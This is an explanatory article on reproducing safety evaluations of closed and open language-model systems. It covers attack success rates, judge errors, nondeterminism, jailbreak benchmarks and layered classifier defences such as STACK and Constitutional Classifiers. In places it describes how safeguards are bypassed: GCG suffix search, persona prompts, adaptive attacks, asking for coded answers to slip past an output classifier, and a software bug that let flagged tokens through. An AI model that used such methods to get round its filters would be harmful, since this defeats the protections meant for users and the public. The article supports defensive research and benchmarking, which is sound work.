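# Reproducing evaluations of closed LLM systems and benchmarking their defences

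## What is tested when an LLM system is tested

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most users don't have a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back replies. Software developers do the same through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Researchers test these services for security as well as skill. They measure how often an attacker can obtain forbidden material, such as instructions for building a weapon, and how much a defence lowers that rate. Anyone who wants to check these measurements later has to know exactly which system was tested.

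Strictly speaking, the *model* is only the trained weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and the code needed to run them. The *system* is everything between a user's request and the reply, including the model, hidden instructions, filters, tools, routing rules and serving software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses "closed model" for what is here called a system, defining it as a service that takes in text, puts it through a hidden procedure and emits text. The procedure may include several language models, along with preprocessing (whatever happens to the request before a model sees it) and postprocessing (whatever happens to the output before the user sees it). A paper that reports an attack on ChatGPT also tested a system, even if its title calls the target a model.

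### From request to reply

When a tester sends a question worded to get past the safeguards, the provider's servers first check the account. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists user, region and account tier among the things that can determine what a request reaches, since providers try out new versions on some users first and apply special policies to some accounts. The servers then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the provider or developer, before the tester's words. A safeguard classifier, a separate detector, may check the request and block it. If the request passes, a routing rule picks the model and machine that will handle it. The model generates an answer, perhaps after searching the web or calling another tool, and a second classifier may check that answer before it is sent. A blocked request can be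 refused or answered by a fallback, a different and usually weaker model. The order of these steps differs between products, and some products lack some of them.

| Stage | What a tester can see | What usually stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | Own account type and region | Membership of a trial group; special policies on the account |
| System prompt | Own instructions; for a few products, part of the provider's | The rest of the provider's text |
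| Input classifier | On some APIs, a block and its category | The detector, its version and its threshold |
| Choice of model | The name requested and the name returned | The machine, the serving software, the routing rule |
| Generation | The text; sometimes token probabilities and a few settings | The weights, the numerical precision, the other requests on the same machine |
| Output classifier | On some APIs, a flag | Any text the filter removed or altered |
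| Fallback | On some APIs, a note that another model answered | Elsewhere, possibly the whole event |

How much of the middle column a tester gets depends on the provider. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents fairly detailed refusal responses for Claude Fable 5. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns the ordinary success code, HTTP 200, with the stop reason "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber", and an explanation whose wording Anthropic warns developers not to rely on. A test script that looks only for error codes will therefore miss the block. A script that logs only the stop reason can't distinguish the block from a refusal by the model itself, because both have the same stop reason. Only the category field shows that a classifier stepped in, and which one.

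Developers can also ask the API to retry a blocked request on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and the reply then notes the switch. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, explains that Inspect records which model served each generation. It adds that the retry feature works only on Anthropic's own API. If the tester reaches the same model through the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex or Azure, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the setting. The same model name and test script can therefore test two different systems. The classifiers are also part of the system outside the weights, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 comes with them and Mythos 5 does not. Deciding which model a score belongs to when a fallback answers is a separate problem.

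Other providers expose different fragments. The sample reply in Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* includes separate filter results for the prompt and the output, in categories such as violence and self-harm, and a code called `system_fingerprint`. OpenAI introduced this code in 2023 to indicate changes on its side. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI has never published the code's precise meaning, now marks it as deprecated, and leaves it out of its newer API.

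### Names and the things they lead to

A *configuration* is the exact combination of weights, prompts, filters, settings, software and hardware that served a given request. People outside the provider never see the whole configuration, only a name. "gpt-4o" is an *alias*, a general name that OpenAI can point to different versions over time. "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" names a *snapshot*, a version offered under a fixed label, which in this case includes a date. It is a *closed snapshot* because OpenAI has not released the weights. A dated name is better to cite than an alias, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the provider can still change the configuration behind it.

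With *open weights*, the researcher has the model itself. Michaelov and colleagues ask for the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and get its full probability distribution. A researcher can store a copy, run the model without any filter or hidden prompt, and give another laboratory the same files if the licence permits.

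### What testers count

A *defence* is any measure meant to stop misuse or manipulation, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. Defences are usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that a *judge* counts as having produced the forbidden result. If the judge counts 30 of 200 attempts as successful, the rate is 15%.

The judge can be a person, a rule or, most often now, another language model, and its faults affect the score. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that research on attacks against LLMs is making no real progress, lists several of these faults. Many judges count every answer that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the content is harmless. A defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever both miss. *A Systematic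 Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) adds that if the judge is a hosted closed model, its provider may update it between studies, which can change the score even if the system under test is the same.

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a tester also needs to measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Ideally the tester would also measure the broader loss of usefulness, which is harder because people use LLMs for an open-ended range of tasks. The choice of attacks matters as much as the choice of judge. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A defence that stops a stock list of old attack prompts may fail against the first person who studies how it works, and testers who use only that list won't detect this weakness.

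### Repeating, reproducing, confirming

People use "reproducible" for at least three things. A team *repeats* a run when it sends the same prompts again with the same set-up. Another team *reproduces* a result when it takes the same artefact, meaning the same weights or configuration, follows the published method and gets the same figure within the expected error. A team *confirms* a conclusion when it finds that it holds on a different artefact, for instance that a filter which halved successful attacks on one model also halves them on another. Confirmation on a second model is little evidence that the original figure was right, and a reproduced figure may hold only for the model tested.

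Reproduction in this sense requires the same artefact, and many papers do not identify the one they tested. Laskar and colleagues cite a review by Balloccu and others of 212 papers that evaluated LLMs. Of these, 90.6% made their prompts available and 53.3% their code, but only 29.3% stated the model version. The reviewed papers date from 2024 or earlier, and reporting may have improved since. For a hosted system, stating the version would still not be enough. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that when a second team tests a system with the same name and gets a different figure, it cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the two methods differed, or the system changed.

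### Why the same request gets different answers

Even mere repetition is less simple than it sounds, because a hosted system can answer one prompt in many ways without any update at all. Part of this is deliberate. At each step the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, the logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

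It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1. The more likely token has a probability of 73% at $T=1$ and 88% at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%, and at $T=0$ the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Because the draw is random, the same attack prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. A prompt that works in 2% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, so an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts.

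Greedy decoding does not remove the randomness on most hosted systems, though in theory it should. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that kept three significant digits would get 1230 if it added 4 to 1230 and then added another 4, because it would round down each time. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1240. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most LLMs, keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones. This usually makes no difference to the text. When two tokens are almost equally probable, however, it can change which one is chosen, and all the text after that token may then differ.

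Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute changes in the order of addition between identical requests to the scheduling of the many threads that a GPU runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time. It attributes the changes to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which its arithmetic routines add numbers depends on how many requests there are. The calculation is deterministic for the whole batch, but no user knows or controls who else is in it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also treats rounding and parallel processing as an incomplete explanation unless batching is included.

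The laboratory asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the laboratory used routines that always add in the same order, whatever the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions. Someone who runs open weights can choose to accept the slowdown, but a customer of a hosted system depends on the provider to do so.

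Hardware also causes results to vary. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups on AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems. In the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. The 9-point figure is a worst case. The same model varied by about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set, and the two models that do not write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on either set. The study measured accuracy in mathematics and code, not attack success rates. But a single token can also make the difference between a refusal and a compliant answer, so the results of borderline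 attacks probably vary too.

Outsiders can observe the effect on a commercial service. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the prompt "x" over two weeks and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities (logprobs) it gave to the possible next tokens. The values fluctuated around a stable average. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI promised developers only "(mostly) consistent outputs" if they fixed the seed, the number that starts the random draw. Fixing the seed makes the draw repeatable but doesn't remove differences in rounding. A single changed answer is therefore no evidence that a provider has updated anything, and a tester who wants to show a change has to compare distributions of answers.

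### What was different about image classifiers

Research on attacking machine-learning models began under easier conditions. The standard target was an image classifier, a network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by a small amount, commonly up to 8/255 (eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255), and succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. The metric was accuracy on a set of test images. Researchers knew the architecture and the training data and could work directly with the weights. If one researcher claimed that a defence kept accuracy at 60% under attack, another could load the same network, design an adaptive attack within the same pixel limit and publish a lower figure for it.

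Rando and colleagues acknowledge that research under fixed, public conditions had limited success. Robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade, and many evaluations of defences were poor even though everything was public. But those conditions did let others find the errors.

For LLMs, they argue that this check has largely gone. Many influential models are closed, and providers update them silently, so it is unclear which version a study tested. Researchers now face an entire system, possibly with several layers of preprocessing, postprocessing and other defences, instead of one well-defined model. They therefore cannot confirm that a behaviour persists from one snapshot to the next or reliably benchmark a proposed defence. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which runs such systems. The argument is strongest for a chat product reached through an alias.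 Dated snapshots and refusal categories weaken it somewhat, but neither shows outsiders how the system is configured.

Researchers respond in three ways. Michaelov and colleagues would use open-weight models for most scientific comparisons, since their weights stay fixed and anyone with enough computing power can run them, but this excludes the products that most people use. Evaluators concerned with the safety of those products test the deployed system, including its filters, because that is what an attacker faces, and they accept that the result may not hold after the next update. Ristea and Mavroudis want to make closed systems identifiable, through cryptographic proof from the provider or regular probing from outside, so that later testers can determine whether a name still refers to the configuration tested earlier.

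## The case for comparing defences on fixed, open models

Suppose one team tests a filter on a hosted chatbot in March and reports that 10% of attacks succeed. In June, another team tests a rival filter on the same chatbot and reports 5%. The rival filter may be better, but the provider may also have changed the chatbot in between. If both teams had run their tests on the same stored weights, they could rule out such a change. Michaelov and colleagues explain why this matters for science in general, and divide the difficulty with closed systems into three problems.

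### Three problems with closed systems

The *versioning problem* is that a result holds only for the version that produced it. The problem would remain even if providers never changed the system behind a model name, because they retire old models. A well-known comparison of ChatGPT's behaviour in March and June 2023 used two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI no longer offers either, so nobody can repeat the study. Providers could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all three.

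The *credit assignment problem* is that outsiders can't tell which part of a system produced a behaviour. A model connected to a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model alone, and a tester who sees only the answers may credit the model. Refusals are just as ambiguous, and someone building a better defence needs to know which part produced them. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve this. If providers solved the versioning problem, testers could compare closed systems as complete products but still wouldn't learn why one did better.

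The *information restriction problem* is that a closed system returns text and little else. Suppose a researcher is testing whether a model has learned that a camper without a pillow could stuff a sweater with leaves but not with water. With the weights, the researcher can compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" directly. A hosted service returns only the generated word, or at best the probabilities of a few likely words. Asking the model for the probabilities doesn't solve this, because a model has no access to its own output distribution.

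How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to establish. The table gives Michaelov and colleagues' verdicts, each with an example from research on defences.

| Goal | Is a closed system enough? | Are open weights enough? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence proof | Yes | Yes | A filtered product gave out forbidden instructions at least once |
| Producing a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes | A model writes code for a new filter, and engineers test the code |
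| Evaluating one model | Only if someone solves versioning | Yes | The model complies with 15% of attacks |
| Comparing models | Only if someone solves versioning and credit assignment | Yes | One model resists attacks better than another |
| Explaining behaviour from outputs | Only if someone solves all three problems | Yes | Extra safety training caused the improvement |
| Explaining behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code | A particular internal signal triggers refusals |

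The first row matters for security. One transcript of a product giving forbidden instructions proves that this can happen, even if the provider changes the product the next day. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed systems in research on how products affect their users, since those are the products people use. They object to comparing and explaining closed systems as if they were stable scientific objects. This objection applies to claims that one defence works better than another, because those claims are comparisons.

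### Smaller questions with clearer answers

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of image classifiers. Researchers proposed many defences, and adaptive attacks later broke more than 50 of those published at leading conferences. Open access to the defended models made this possible, and the field later added public leaderboards with standard attacks.

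Full access matters for a mathematical reason too. Schwinn and colleagues define the worst case for a model $f$ and an input $x$ as

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d_{out}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use and $d_{out}$ measures how far the output moves. Nobody can compute this maximum for a realistic model. An attack gives a lower bound, because it shows that the output can move at least this far. A stronger search gives a tighter bound, and the strongest searches on image classifiers used the weights. On a closed system, a low attack success rate may mean that the defence is good or that the tester searched badly, and the tester has few ways to find out which. Some commercial models became resistant to a widely publicised attack of 2023 soon after its publication. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders still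 can't tell whether the providers made the models more robust or found a way to block that attack.

Having the weights helps less with LLMs than it did with image classifiers. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps as with pixels, and automated attacks often fail even on undefended models that people can break by hand. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want researchers to simplify the task as well as open the model. They suggest narrow tests, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can check without an LLM judge. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the user supplies a particular hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists and can measure exactly how close a search comes to finding it. Such a test measures the attack algorithm without requiring the tester to decide what counts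 as harm.

Rando and colleagues want each paper on attacks to declare whether it aims to find real vulnerabilities or to build scientific understanding. Showing that a live product gives dangerous help is worthwhile even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely. They recommend that research aimed at scientific understanding focus on formal, well-defined sub-problems, where researchers can measure progress and build on each other's results. They argue that if the field can't solve those, it has little hope of solving the larger problem.

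Schwinn and colleagues concede that narrow problems can also mislead. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when someone altered the colours. People rather than automated attacks discovered that simple rewordings of a harmful request got past most leading LLMs. A real attacker also faces input and output filters and account monitoring, as well as the model. Schwinn and colleagues would therefore keep some research on commercial systems, ideally through research APIs that guarantee a fixed version for a stated period.

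### What an open benchmark has to fix

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for open comparisons of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past safeguards. HarmBench gave researchers a common framework for comparing automated attacks and models' refusals, and used a specially trained classifier to judge the responses. JailbreakBench provided 100 harmful goals, standard assumptions about the attacker and a shared evaluation set-up, and required those who submitted attacks to publish their prompts. Both benchmarks fixed several parts of the evaluation that researchers had previously chosen separately for each paper.

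Fixing the weights alone doesn't achieve much. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack, GCG, on the same open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with small differences in set-up. GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string of tokens to append to a request. One difference was the *chat template*, the fixed text and markers that show the model where the system prompt, the user's words and its reply begin.

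| Set-up | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Template from the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
| Template recommended by Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
| Meta's template, weights rounded to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Beyer and colleagues think a researcher might choose any of these set-ups in good faith. A researcher who tested the undefended model with the set-up in the top row and the defended model with the one in the bottom row would report a large improvement even if the defence did nothing.

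The prompts also need to be held constant, because "tested on HarmBench" can refer to different sets. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of attacks, defences and judges, used 200 HarmBench goals, while the toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) includes 520. Many papers use only a selection, sometimes as few as 40 or 50 prompts, and don't explain how they chose it. Results from small sets are also imprecise. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. With 100 independent prompts per defence, a difference between success rates of 50% and 40% could easily arise by chance.

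Another choice is the *attack budget*, the amount of effort an attacker may spend. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, without using any attack technique. With 5 tries per request, 58% succeeded at least once. With 15 tries the figure was 83%, and with 80 tries it was 98%. An attack that gets 80 tries will therefore look far better than one that gets 5, even if it contributes nothing. Luo and Han use this formula:

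$$\text{ASR}_{\max q}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

$D$ is the set of harmful goals, $Q_{d,n,v}$ is the $n$-th attempt at goal $d$ with variant $v$ of the attack, and $I$ equals 1 if the judge counts the attempt as a success and 0 otherwise. A goal counts as broken if any attempt within the query limit $q$ succeeds. Attacks with more variants get fewer attempts per variant. The limit is the same for all attacks of one type but ranges from 5 to 80 across types, so success rates still can't be compared between types.

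Finally, the judge has to stay the same, and one fixed judge may still be unfair. Beyer and colleagues scored more than five million answers with two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. The models in that comparison were all derived from Mistral 7B. Since a defence changes how a model phrases its answers, it can shift the judge's error rate as well as the real success rate. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method.

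### Errors in the test software

*AdversariaLLM*, from a group at the Technical University of Munich, tests the effect of correcting errors in the test software. It identifies mistakes in how existing tools handle tokens, chat templates and batches of prompts. Its toolbox runs 12 attacks on open-weight models.

The token problem arises because attacks such as GCG search among sequences of tokens, while a user of a real service types text. The tokenizer may split that text differently, for instance by merging the last characters of the request with the first characters of the attack string. The sequence that worked in the laboratory then can't occur in practice. Earlier tools checked only the attack string and missed merges at its edges, so *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of GCG with 750,000 candidate strings, the new check rejected 2% more candidates than the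 earlier checks. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the earlier checks were impossible.

Other corrections made attacks stronger. Prompts need spaces and end markers in exact places, and if the test software misplaces them, part of the attack's optimisation goes into forcing the model into an unnatural format. Correcting these and the other token errors raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, prompts and attack algorithms. The published curve is for GCG against Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Beyer and colleagues had already reported a 28% effect from misplaced whitespace for the same attack and model, but Beyer is also the contact author for *AdversariaLLM*, so this is not independent confirmation. Anyone who tested a defence with the faulty code would have overestimated it, and the error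 did not depend on whether the model was open or closed.

Batching can change a model's output on a researcher's own computer as well as on commercial servers. When the standard software processed prompts of different lengths together, Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token outputs matched those from running each prompt alone only 19% of the time. The toolbox's new routine raised this to 71%. The toolbox also stores every token sent to the model, which exposes problems such as a template that inserts today's date and so changes the test from one day to the next.

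*AdversariaLLM*'s companion package, JudgeZoo, collects 13 judges from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the published ones. However, *AdversariaLLM* has a serious gap for comparing defences, because it treats the defence as part of the model and doesn't yet directly support defences added around the model, such as SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt before it reaches the model. Much of what commercial providers rely on is this kind of added defence.

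Michaelov and colleagues also warn that open weights alone guarantee little. A model may refuse test prompts from memory if they were in its training data, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish that data. A few projects, such as Pythia and OLMo, also release their training data and code, which lets researchers check the data for test prompts.

### Open models, closed tests

Newer benchmarks are designed to keep up with new attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to turn published papers into code for a common test program. Its versions of 30 attacks had success rates on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. That is encouraging, though large errors in opposite directions could also produce an average near zero. All 30 attacks were then run on ten models with GPT-4o as the judge, so a closed model determines the scores.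 *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) similarly combines a toolkit for designing tests with a benchmark that covers attacks, defences and judges.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, reports tests of eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful prompts in eleven categories. The researchers sent each prompt unaltered, then in versions altered by known jailbreak techniques. Their main measure is the *Resilience Gap*, the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Comparing the two conditions distinguishes systems that are easy to attack from those that give unsafe answers even without an attack.

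But Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, the code and the judge's exact configuration from the public. They argue that open prompts let developers train against the test, and open judges let them optimise for the score, so results improve without any gain in robustness. Publication could also help attackers. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions.

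Keeping the prompts private makes some results hard to explain. Three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest that these systems may have recognised the style of a jailbreak or failed to understand the altered prompt, or that the judge made mistakes. Anyone can download the models, but without the prompts an outsider can't find out which explanation is right. AILuminate, the consortium's ordinary safety benchmark, offers a possible compromise, with a public practice set and a private official one. The public set lets others check the method, and a large difference between a system's two scores would suggest that its developer had trained on the public prompts.

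### Whether the results carry over

Most people use closed products, so a comparison on open models has limited practical value unless its results carry over to closed ones. Some of the most useful data on this comes from Luo and Han, who ran 19 attacks on three open models (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and three closed ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4).

Rankings of attacks carried over poorly between models. An attack called DSN succeeded for 97% of goals on Llama 2 and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4, while another, Adaptive, succeeded for 2% on Llama 2 and 44% on Claude. Three attacks that prompt the model to play a fixed persona worked well on Vicuna, but on GPT-4o and Claude they did worse than plain harmful requests. One attack, SeqBreak, succeeded on all six models, at rates from 60% to 100%.

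But these differences don't match the split between open and closed models. Adaptive had a 100% success rate on Llama 3 and 2% on Llama 2, both open. The closed GPT-3.5 was about as easy to break as the open Vicuna. Age seems to explain part of this, and *SoK* found that newer models generally had lower average attack success than older fine-tuned ones. Someone who tests on a single open model from 2023 will learn little about current products, and may learn little about current open models.

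Luo and Han did better with defences. They chose three combinations using tests on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then used a largely different set of harmful goals to test them on two newer closed models. The figures are average percentage reductions in attack success.

| Defence | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input guards, altered prompt, output guards | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
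| Input guards and output guards | 94.6 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| Two small input guards | 86.7 | 90.4 | 84.8 |

The order is the same in every column, although the top two are almost level on Gemini. The ranking by usefulness is less stable. Luo and Han recommended the middle combination for applications that most need good answers, because it damaged ordinary replies least in the original tests, but the combination with the altered prompt did less damage on both newer models.

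This is moderate evidence that comparisons of added defences carry over from one model to another. It involves only three combinations, all of which had already done well, and half of the original test bed was a closed model. Luo and Han also picked their attacks using undefended models, so an adaptive attack might produce a different ranking. There is still reason to expect some transfer, because an input guard checks only the prompt and so gives the same result whichever model it protects. The model affects only which of the prompts that get past the guard succeed.

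This reasoning doesn't extend to defences trained into a model's weights. Independent researchers can compare these only on open models, because they can't install them in a closed one. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), for example, covers defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The study tested eight closed and seven open-weight models, but all eight of its specially defended variants were open-weight.

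Absolute rates have to be considered separately from rankings, because a 70% success rate on an open model gives no grounds for expecting 70% on a commercial product. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open-weight ones. The highest rate the study singles out among the proprietary models, 93.3%, belonged to an old version of GPT-3.5, which again suggests that age matters.

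Luo and Han left the most advanced closed systems out of their main tests because attacks almost never succeeded against them in pilot runs, which left little for a defence to reduce. They also worried that providers might apply stricter filters to accounts that sent many forbidden requests, which would make later runs impossible to compare with earlier ones. Their results therefore support using open models to rank added defences for ordinary commercial models, but do not show whether the rankings would hold for the most advanced ones.

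### Open copies of layered safeguards

Researchers can narrow the gap by building an open copy of the whole system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) did this in *STACK* by placing one classifier before Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and another after it. The design follows the layered safeguards Anthropic had described for its own products. Each classifier gives a score between 0 and 1, and the system returns the model's answer only if both scores are below set thresholds.

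McKenzie and colleagues controlled every part of the system, so they could adjust the thresholds until every version refused 15% of harmless requests, which a customer of a closed service can't do. They then compared how many attacks each version stopped. That refusal rate is too high for most real products, so the set-up favoured the defence. They also kept each classifier smaller than the model it guarded, as a company would to save money and time.

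The best classifier was Gemma 2, an ordinary open model, with a few worked examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained for this purpose from the same base model. With Gemma 2 in place, standard attacks never succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use, but an adaptive attack succeeded on 71%. McKenzie and colleagues also found that attacks prepared on one such system can work to some extent on another that the attacker has never accessed.

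An open copy of a closed system is useful for design questions, such as how much protection an output classifier adds or how low its threshold should be. It can't show how often attacks succeed against a particular product, because the provider trains its own classifiers on private data and may also use account bans and human review.

### How far open models trail

Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, complain that few open models can act as effective agents (programs that use tools to carry out tasks). If open models can't do the tasks that make an attack dangerous, researchers can't use them to study defences for agents. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cited an estimate that open-weight models had historically been at least six months behind closed ones, but added that the gap was closing.

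By October 2026 the best open-weight models had nearly caught up with the best closed ones on at least one demanding task. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) uses a multi-stage test in which models work with cyber-threat reports and write rules to detect attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best open-weight and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on every measure, with each group leading on some. The typical open model was still weaker than the typical closed one, with a median of 0.57 against 0.71 for writing database queries and 0.80 against 0.88 for the detection rule. These results weaken the complaint that there is a lack of capable open models, though one benchmark can't establish that open models have caught up in general.

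The best open models are hard to run, however. Qwen3.8-2.4T, which led one stage of that test, has 2.4 trillion parameters, judging by its name. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would need about 4.8 terabytes of memory, as much as 50 of the 96-gigabyte GPUs that Luo and Han used. Few university groups have such equipment. Michaelov and colleagues suggest renting access from companies that host open-weight models. This solves only part of the versioning problem, although they consider it a full solution. The customer knows which weights the company claims to run, but the company still chooses the number format and may choose the chat template. In tests by Beyer and colleagues, each of these choices changed the attack success rate by several percentage points.

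## The case for testing the system as deployed

An attacker who wants weapon-making instructions from a commercial chatbot has to get past all the safeguards the provider has placed around the model. The same safeguards can block a chemistry student's harmless question. Researchers who test deployed systems prefer a result that may soon be out of date to a stable one for a bare model that users and attackers never encounter.

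Much of the protection can lie outside the weights, so a researcher who obtained the weights and ran them alone would miss it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, explains that classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Some categories of request are blocked and others trigger a fallback, as with Claude Fable 5. Opus 5.5 hands certain biology questions to Opus 5, which has no such fallback for biology. Anthropic is also working on using signs of an account's trustworthiness to reduce wrongful blocks.

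A test of the bare model overstates the deployed system's risk if filters would have caught most of the successful attacks. It understates the risk if the product gives the model tools, because an attacker can then try to make it delete files or send emails. Faults in the surrounding software also affect the risk. During a test of Anthropic's classifiers, one attacker seemed to have defeated them completely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier had flagged the harmful output, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through. Testing the model and the classifier separately would have missed this error.

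### Training classifiers from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. An LLM without safety training writes sample requests and answers for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these samples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another LLM invents new attacks. Anthropic uses the results and a stock of harmless text to train smaller or similar LLMs as classifiers. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data.

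The original design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, so that users don't have to wait for the complete text. After each token it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops as soon as this estimate passes a threshold and can't reverse the decision, so the highest estimate so far is what counts:

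$$p(\text{harmful}\mid t_{1:T'})=\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $t_{1:T'}$ is the answer up to token $T'$, $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues first train on each token's own estimate and gradually shift to the maximum.

The output classifier does not receive the request, so an attacker could evade it by asking the model to answer in a code that only someone who has read the request would understand. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code.

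### What the first tests found

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their defence, and their best-known results come from different ones. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It underwent red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic organised this as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and told them how the system was built. Their task was to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on the great majority of questions in a field. There were ten target questions, and the top reward was $15,000.

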